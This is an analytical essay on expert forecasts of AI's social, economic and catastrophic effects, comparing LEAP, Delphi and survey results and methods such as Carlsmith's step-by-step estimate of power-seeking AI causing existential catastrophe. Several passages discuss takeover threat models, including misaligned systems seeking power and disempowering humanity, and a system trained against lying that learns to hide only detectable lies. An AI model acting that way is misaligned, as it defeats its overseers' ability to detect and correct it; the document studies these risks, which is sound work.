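The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so somebody has to decide before a forecast of rapid progress can be scored, and the panel can do that by voting. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but LEAP could also have asked for a plain probability, as titotal recommends.

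Karger and colleagues came closer to doing so. The economists in their survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14% and a median of 10%. The averages were 12.6% for superforecasters and 18.1% for the public. These figures are the probabilities that a panel of experts would judge the rapid scenario the best match out of three. AI could fall well short of the rapid scenario in some areas, such as robotics, and still match it better than the other two.

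Using 14% instead of 23% only slightly lowers the earlier estimate of the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, from about 3.8% to 3.1%. But both figures may already be too low. Karger and colleagues note that LEAP panelists surveyed in February 2026 put more weight on rapid progress than the participants in their study did.

AI also seems to have been improving faster than the panel expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey's eighth wave began, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

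### Democracy and crime

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same until 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of roughly 25% that it will reach four or more if AI progress is rapid. Four would mean that two of the other eight countries (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) had become authoritarian. The median probability of five or more was 5%.

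This forecast is one of the few that give a probability for a major second-order effect. The experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Whether anyone uses those tools to end a democracy depends on how governments, courts and voters respond.

The 25% includes some risk that would exist without AI, because some of these countries might become authoritarian anyway. The institute compares the 25% with the overall forecast of no change, but that forecast is a median. An expert whose median forecast is two authoritarian states could still see a substantial chance of four. Measuring AI's contribution would require the probability of at least four authoritarian states if progress is slow. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, the chance of both rapid progress and at least four authoritarian states is about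 3.5%.

The panel forecast how much money victims would lose to cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. Many respondents expected much of the future increase to come from criminals deceiving people with deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages.

The median forecasts for annual cybercrime losses in 2031 are $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and would reach about $87 billion in 2031 if they kept growing at that rate. The slow forecast implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2031, and the rapid one about 22%, so the forecasts don't support the idea that AI will make cybercrime grow faster than it already has. Perhaps the experts expect banks and the public to learn to defend themselves, or perhaps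 they think the growth between 2022 and 2025 was unusual.

Most of these losses would be first-order effects, since criminals would be using AI directly. A figure for money lost doesn't cover the second-order effects, which would come from people's reactions, for example if they stopped trusting phone calls from relatives.

### Health, wealth and happiness

In LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's possible benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty, in which case the lives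 saved would be a second-order effect.

US life expectancy, now 79 years, rises to 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and to 95 in the rapid one. That ten-year difference is nearly as large as the country's 13-year gain between 1946 and 2023. Many respondents expected richer people to gain more of those years.

The panel expected a similar inequality between countries. If progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year over the past two decades. The forecast for emerging and developing economies was close to 6%, which is higher than their 4.4% growth in 2025 but about the same as their average in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Poorer countries would then lose a traditional route to development, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs into more productive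 ones.

Experts think changes much larger than these medians are possible. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10% in 2050. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in just over seven years.

Despite these gains, the panel expected people to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are now. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a similar answer for the US. The average American rated their life at 6.7 in 2024, and the economists forecast 6.5 for 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

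The panel may still expect large social changes. Some forecasters pointed out that the global average hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, though both changed many lives. An average can also stay flat while some people become much happier and others lose what one respondent called their purpose. People may also come to depend on a technology that doesn't make them more satisfied. The panel estimated that US chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users accounts for much of that average.

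### The economy

Karger and colleagues collected the most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects, between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample was 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their overall beliefs and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios described what AI would be able to do, so participants had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

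The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, generously describes the 69 participants as "leading economists". Only two came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers approached, which included Nobel prize winners, and 63% had never published in one of the top five economics journals. About 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this can't correct for other differences between people who will spend eight hours on a survey about AI and people who won't.

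The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| Measure (US) | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
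| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The economists think AI can become very capable by 2030 without making the economy grow much faster. They gave a combined probability of 61% to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their overall growth forecast is barely above the recent rate. In their written explanations, they often cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

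But small differences in growth add up, and an economy that follows the rapid-scenario forecasts would be 25% larger in 2050 than one that follows the overall forecasts. The rapid-scenario figures also have precedents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the richest tenth of US households last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939, and the share of adults in the labour force was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

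#### Ten million jobs

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would remove about 10 million people from the US labour force by 2050. They compare the participation rates that economists forecast under rapid progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million.

They describe these as lost jobs, but some of the 10 million might have retired early because they had become richer. As with LEAP's conditional forecasts, AI may also not be responsible for the whole gap. The unemployment rate would hardly reflect the change, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Economists expect it to be only 6% in 2050 even if progress is rapid.

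The economists' overall forecast for participation in 2050 is 58.3%, while the Congressional Budget Office projects about 62%. Most of this difference has little to do with rapid AI progress, since the economists forecast 59.2% even if progress is slow. They seem to be more pessimistic about participation in general.

#### The less likely outcomes

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When the researchers combined the economists' ranges for 2050 in the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance of a participation rate below 45%. A fall that large would mean tens of millions of people outside the labour force, which has no precedent in modern US history. Multiplying that one-in-seven chance by the 14% probability of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance of both. The total chance of such a fall is somewhat higher, since it could also happen without rapid progress by 2030.

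Other researchers have given much larger estimates of growth. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of "explosive" growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if companies develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He thinks most tasks now exposed to AI are of low value or too hard to automate reliably.

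### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argues that Acemoglu and the believers in explosive growth disagree about how capable AI will become more than about what capable AI will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in their economists' forecasts into parts.

The method relies on a standard formula. If Y is the outcome, such as growth in 2030, and S is the scenario for AI progress, then

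Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. The researchers then split each term into uncertainty, meaning the range a single forecaster considers possible, and disagreement between forecasters.

For growth in 2030, individual forecasters' uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 79% of the variation, and their uncertainty about which scenario would happen accounted for another 5%. Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario made up 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up only 0.3%. For labour-force participation in 2050, the same two kinds of disagreement made up 40% and 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about how the economy will respond.

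The result is less decisive than it seems because two forecasters can both assume "rapid" progress but imagine different technology, perhaps one with capable robots and one without. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about the economy. The researchers acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because participants' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

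Their calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one category. Economists disagreed widely about which of the two was more likely. A quarter gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The calculation therefore counts much of this disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy.

Another problem with the forecasts for 2050 is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist may think AI will still be just an assistant in 2050, while another expects it to overtake human workers in 2035. Both could assign the same low probability to rapid progress by 2030 and then make very different forecasts for employment in 2050. The calculation would count that as a disagreement about how the economy responds to AI, although the two might agree about how AI that overtakes human workers would affect jobs.

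## What does a direct comparison of the two show?

Few forecasts of social change are given as probabilities, so it is hard to say whether a given change is more likely than a catastrophe. One study avoided this problem by having specialists rate both kinds of harm on a single scale, and several risks of each kind received almost the same rating. But that result depends heavily on how the scale defines a catastrophe, and forecasts from the LEAP panel suggest that which kind of harm is more likely depends on the thresholds used.

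### Twenty-four risks on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, the members saw how everyone had answered, read each other's anonymous comments and could change their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the rest, and the comments help clear up misunderstandings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

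Experts assessed 24 risks, dividing 100 points for each among five levels of harm over the next five years. Level 3, "substantial", means up to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. Level 4, "severe", means up to a million deaths or losses of up to $10 billion. Level 5, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. This threshold for catastrophe is much lower than LEAP's. The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective measures.

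Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in this field | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
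| Competitive dynamics (a race between companies or states) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power and wealth | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The mean severities differ by only 0.05 points, and the intervals overlap. Weapons and dangerous capabilities could lead to mass death, while centralisation of power is a social change, yet the specialists in each field put the chance of catastrophic harm at roughly one in five. Competitive dynamics is an odd entry because it is more a cause of the other risks than a harm in itself. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it an "instrumental risk" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

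Mean severity is a poor guide to how much harm the experts expect. Averaging gives every step between levels equal weight, although far more lives separate the higher levels. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people (level 3), while another has a 50% chance of doing almost nothing (level 1) and a 50% chance of killing a million people (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 3, but the second has 10,000 times as many expected deaths.

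Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophic harm gives a different order from ranking them by mean severity. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones had a higher chance of catastrophic harm than false information did, at about 17%, but a lower mean severity. The specialists in that field must have put more of their remaining points on mild outcomes. They seem to think such systems will do either limited damage or a great deal.

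#### What "catastrophic" covers

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, gives 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Such an outcome need not involve a million deaths. An expert on the centralisation of power was probably thinking of permanent authoritarian rule, and an expert on fraud could rate an outcome at level 5 for financial losses alone. US victims reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of it.

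Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. If so, the scale understates how bad the centralisation of power would be, and the near-tie between social and physical risks is weak evidence about which would do more harm.

The 18 probabilities also can't be added up. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

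1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

But the same event could count under several headings. For example, a race between companies could lead one to release a model that criminals then use to attack power grids. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one occurring would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask for the combined probability.

A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the team's forum post about the study, raised a different objection by asking how much the probabilities would change if the questions had covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have increased these risks at all, and may just have become one of the ways they could happen. This objection is strongest for inequality and false information, which have many other causes. Researchers could answer it by asking for both probabilities,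 as LEAP did for catastrophes.

The experts' estimates may also all be too high. The experts qualified through their work on AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated the subjects closest to their own work. Any bias would affect the comparison less if specialists on social risks overestimate as much as specialists on weapons, but nobody has checked whether they do.

#### What mitigation changes

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The last three are social or environmental. In their comments, experts blamed economies of scale and feedback between commercial and political power, which safeguards built into a model can't remove.

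This is only weak evidence that catastrophes are easier to prevent than social harms. The chance of catastrophic harm fell by about two-fifths for both dangerous capabilities (10 percentage points) and the centralisation of power (7 points). Competitive dynamics, which is a problem of institutions, had the largest proportional fall among the top five. Each expert also had to decide what "pragmatic" meant, so specialists in different fields may have imagined very different policies.

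### Why concern is a different question

All 272 experts also saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth (21.6%). Neither disinformation campaigns nor the loss of shared reality had been among the five most severe risks.

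The gap was wider for overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and weaker social ties. It ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry about whatever is most visible outside their own field, or that they may care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture well.

The second explanation is plausible because none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers relationships, skills or a sense of purpose. Overreliance could spoil many friendships without destroying property, breaching anyone's privacy or undermining an election. An expert who expected this would have had nowhere obvious to record it. The twentieth place may therefore reflect the scale as much as the experts' view of the risk.

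AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in October 2023. Grace and colleagues report that 1,345 of them rated whether 11 scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years.

| Scenario | Share answering "substantial" or "extreme" |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
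| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The researchers also ranked the scenarios by how extreme the concern was. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, one place above people spending less time with each other because they spend more with AI.

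Grace and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether AI researchers think a scenario deserves concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. The results therefore don't show that researchers think misinformation is a bigger danger than a rogue AI. Suppose a researcher measures concern as probability times harm, with harm on a scale from 0 to 100. She thinks misinformation is 95% likely and would do 5 points of harm, and that a rogue AI is 5% likely and would do 95 points. Her concern is 4.75 for both, although she considers misinformation 19 times as likely.

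The answer options also obscure the difference. A respondent who marks false information as an extreme concern cannot rate human extinction any higher, even if he thinks it would be thousands of times worse. Respondents to the same survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median probability of 5%, which is consistent with the concern ratings. Deepfakes were already circulating by October 2023, so the 86% figure probably largely reflects how likely respondents thought the harm was.

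### The same panel on both subjects

LEAP offers a cleaner comparison because one panel forecast both catastrophes and social changes, often under the same assumptions about AI progress. Its members generally expect AI to have a very large impact. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among experts who answered in both 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. But most members think a catastrophe is unlikely even if AI progresses rapidly.

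The table lists the experts' median forecasts from LEAP's ninth and tenth waves in date order. A dash means the institute's summaries give the figure only for rapid progress.

| Date | Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2031 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | $46 billion | $70 billion |
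| 2040 | World average life satisfaction (0–10) | about 5.5 | about 5.5 |
| By 2040 | At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian | – | 25% |
| By 2040 | At least five are | – | 5% |
| By 2050 | AI catastrophe | 1% | 5% |
| 2050 | Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| 2050 | Advanced economies grow by at least 10% | – | 10% |
| By 2100 | AI catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
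| 2100 | US life expectancy | 85 years | 95 years |

When the panel assumes rapid AI progress, every forecast with two figures changes except the one for life satisfaction. Some of the social changes are improvements, while the chance of catastrophe only rises. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high and cybercrime losses are 52% higher. These figures don't show that the speed of AI progress matters more for catastrophe, because the first is a change in probability and the second a change in amount.

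Turning the cybercrime forecast into a probability makes the two look much more alike. Experts see a 25% chance of at least $93 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid. To estimate the same chance for slow progress, suppose that the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve for percentage differences, and is equally wide in both scenarios. The median of $70 billion and the 25% point at $93 billion give a width of

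σ = ln(93/70)/0.674 ≈ 0.42

With slow progress the median is $46 billion, so $93 billion lies ln(93/46)/0.42 ≈ 1.7 widths above it, and the chance of exceeding $93 billion is about 5%. Rapid progress therefore raises the chance of very high losses about fivefold, the same factor by which it raises the chance of catastrophe by 2050. The exact match is a coincidence, because a different threshold would give a different ratio. But a moderate rise in the typical outcome can accompany a large rise in the chance of an extreme one, which a table of medians doesn't show.

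The forecasts about authoritarian states allow the most direct comparison, since they are already probabilities. With rapid progress, the median chance of at least four authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040 is 25%. The median chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% by 2050, and it should be no higher by 2040, so the political change is at least five times as likely. But raising the threshold to five authoritarian states lowers the chance to 5%, which makes that outcome only about as likely as a catastrophe.

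Even the clear result needs a qualification, because the 25% includes some risk that would exist without AI, while the catastrophe question covers only disasters that AI causes.

### From 50 deaths to 830 million

The probability of a catastrophe also depends on the threshold used to define it. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller AI-driven event, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

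The experts' overall median estimate for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 2%, according to the secondhand reports. The 62% and the 2% give a rough idea of how quickly the risk falls as disasters get larger.

Probabilities this far apart need converting into yearly rates, because 62% leaves room for more than one event. With about 24.5 years left until the end of 2050, the rates are

−ln(0.38)/24.5 ≈ 3.9% a year for the smaller event

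−ln(0.98)/24.5 ≈ 0.08% a year for the catastrophe

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people, is about 48 times rarer than an event that kills 50, but about 17 million times as deadly.

A **power law** is the simplest curve that connects two such points. If R(x) is the yearly rate of events that kill at least x people, then

R(x) = C · x^(−α)

where C is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the rate falls. Here

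α = ln(48)/ln(17,000,000) ≈ 0.23

An exponent this small means that the rate falls slowly. Events at least ten times as deadly are only about 1.7 times rarer. For the largest events to contribute less to expected deaths than the smallest, α would have to be above 1, so that each tenfold increase in deaths made events more than ten times rarer. The expected deaths per year from events that kill between a and b people are

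α/(1 − α) · [b · R(b) − a · R(a)]

Applying this to the LEAP figures gives the following results:

| Deaths in one event | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- |
| 50 to 5,000 | 20 |
| 5,000 to 500,000 | 700 |
| 500,000 to 50 million | 23,000 |
| 50 million to 830 million | 180,000 |
| More than 830 million | at least 680,000 |

Catastrophes account for at least three-quarters of the expected deaths, although smaller disasters are far more common. Ranking AI disasters by probability alone would put them in almost exactly the opposite order from ranking them by expected deaths.

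#### How far to trust the curve

Two points determine the exponent of a power law, but they can't show whether the risk follows one. The true curve might drop steeply after a few thousand deaths and then flatten, for example if an AI system that escapes control either is stopped early or kills nearly everyone. The figures for medium-sized disasters would then be too high. They could also be too low, if AI-assisted pandemics that kill tens of millions are more likely than the curve implies. The 680,000 in the last row doesn't depend on the curve, because it is the catastrophe's yearly rate times 830 million.

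The 62% also includes events that do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, such as a cyberattack on banks. Removing them would lower the rate of deadly events and bring the two rates closer together. If only half of the 62% involved at least 50 deaths, α would be about 0.18, and the largest events would dominate even more.

Both probabilities are medians from separate questions, so it's possible that no single expert holds both views. But the result doesn't depend much on the choice of group. Superforecasters' 70% and their reported 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050 give an exponent α of about 0.30. For α to reach 1, the experts' chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would have to fall from 2% to about 1 in 17 million.

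No group on the panel gave a probability near 1 in 17 million, but the public gave a similar one, 1 in 15 million, for existential risk when the 2022 tournament's organisers asked for odds. Whether the largest disasters dominate expected deaths therefore depends on whether people can distinguish a 1 in 50 chance from a 1 in 17 million chance of something that has never happened.

The curve also leaves out social change. Two more large countries could become authoritarian, or millions of people could lose their friends to chatbots, without adding any deaths to the table. Comparing these losses with those from a catastrophe requires a common unit, and the studies don't agree on one. The Delphi scale puts $100 billion of damage on the same level as a million deaths, while LEAP's definition of its smaller event puts it on the same level as 50. These thresholds probably weren't intended as prices,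 but read that way they value a life at $100,000 and $2 billion respectively.

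## How can a catastrophe that has never happened be given a probability?

At least three-quarters of the expected deaths calculated from the LEAP forecasts depend on the 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Nobody can check that figure by counting past cases, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Forecasters instead compare AI with events that have happened, estimate the probability of each step leading to a catastrophe, or rely on people who have forecast other things well. Careful people using these methods have reached estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

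### Reference classes

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. Those drivers are a **reference class**, a set of past cases similar to the new one. How often the event occurred among them serves as a starting probability, or prior, which the forecaster then adjusts for how the new case differs. Psychologists who study forecasting recommend starting with a reference class because it usually gives more realistic estimates than reasoning from the details of the case alone.

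Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects six classes that superhuman AI might belong to, five of which have a figure for extinction or something comparable.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
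| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average for new species is about 1,200 times the average for known threats, and there are reasons to use either class. Many large mammals died out soon after humans arrived on their continents, and the main arguments for worrying about AI are about what intelligence can do, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. But AI might not cause extinctions in the way that animals do. The low figures for asteroids and supernovas partly reflect how hard it is to kill every human being. That would be hard for an AI system too,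 although, unlike an asteroid, it could search for survivors.

The figure for inventions shows how much can depend on a technical choice. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, and Freitas-Groff needs a starting assumption to get anything else. With the one chosen, a standard curve called Beta(0.5, 0.5), the estimate after n threatening inventions without an extinction is

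0.5/(n + 1)

A list of 81 inventions gives a probability of 0.6% and a list of seven gives about 6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. Grouping the same inventions into a few broad categories therefore produces a much higher risk estimate than listing them one by one. The count of zero past human extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be alive to count one.

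The prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and it contains mistakes, such as a geometric mean that is higher than the largest number it averages.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This is a fair defence of using the method to understand a disagreement. The classes also give more reason to expect humanity to lose power than to expect mass death. The average prior for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control was 16–26%, compared with 0.03–4% for extinction.

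### Step-by-step arguments

Another method splits the disaster into events that must all happen. The forecaster estimates the probability of each event, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. *AI Probability Trees* lists his six figures:

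| Step | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible to build AI that plans, understands the world and beats the best humans at advanced tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that share human goals are much harder to build than systems that only seem to | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
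| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth step depends on whether people can stop such systems in time. Carlsmith thinks they may well succeed, but he puts the chance that they fail at 40%. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect, so failures could become rarer in tests while the underlying problem remained. Some companies or governments might also use systems they know to be unsafe because their rivals use them.

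Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable" in the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Multiplying each of the first five probabilities by 1.15 roughly doubles the result, to 10.3%. That change raises 65% to 75% and 40% to 46%, and few people could say whether 40% or 46% was closer to what they believed.

#### How the choice of steps changes the answer

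In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached 77% using only three steps. He attributes much of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate to real disagreement about AI, but the number of steps may matter too. Three steps averaging just under 92% each multiply to 77%, and six steps at the same average would give 59%.

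In principle, the number of steps shouldn't affect the result. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

is always true, and someone who splits a step in two should give each half a higher probability. In practice, people are reluctant to write 97% next to anything. Ten steps at a cautious-looking 80% each multiply to 11%, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy".

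*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists ways humanity could survive rather than steps towards disaster. Science may fail to produce extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau), or governments may ban it (a cultural plateau). If such AI is built, its goals may be compatible with human survival, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The table shows the chance that each one works, assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

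| Type of forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

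The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is only about three times as high for the optimist. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, since anyone who gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to put the risk below 5%. Their estimate isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because it covers a few thousand years and counts as "doom" a world in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

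The estimate this method produces also depends on how many safeguards the forecaster lists. Cappelen and colleagues mention a possible fifth category for other ways to survive. If that category had a 50% chance of working, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. Merging alignment and oversight into one safeguard with a 50% chance would instead raise the estimate to 12.5%.

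Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. In the easy world each of the four safeguards fails 10% of the time, and in the hard world 90% of the time. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, as it does for the moderate optimist, but the chance that they all fail is

½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

The multiplication rule still works here if the forecaster uses the chance that the second safeguard fails given that the first has failed. That chance is 82%, because if the first has failed, the world is probably the hard one. A forecaster who uses 50% again has forgotten to account for the first failure.

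Both Carlsmith's steps and the survival stories treat disaster as requiring a series of failures. One could equally list what safety requires. If humanity has to get four things right, and each has a 50% chance, the chance of failure is 94%. Eli Lifland makes a similar objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards low estimates because it asks whether people avoid a particular catastrophe, when they need to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

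#### An average of 19% or a typical value of 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on AI forecasts, reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AGI, if built, escapes control and causes a catastrophe. When respondents estimated the same probability directly, the average was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates may be higher because respondents thought of routes to disaster that the steps leave out, or because multiplying many cautious estimates pushes the result down.

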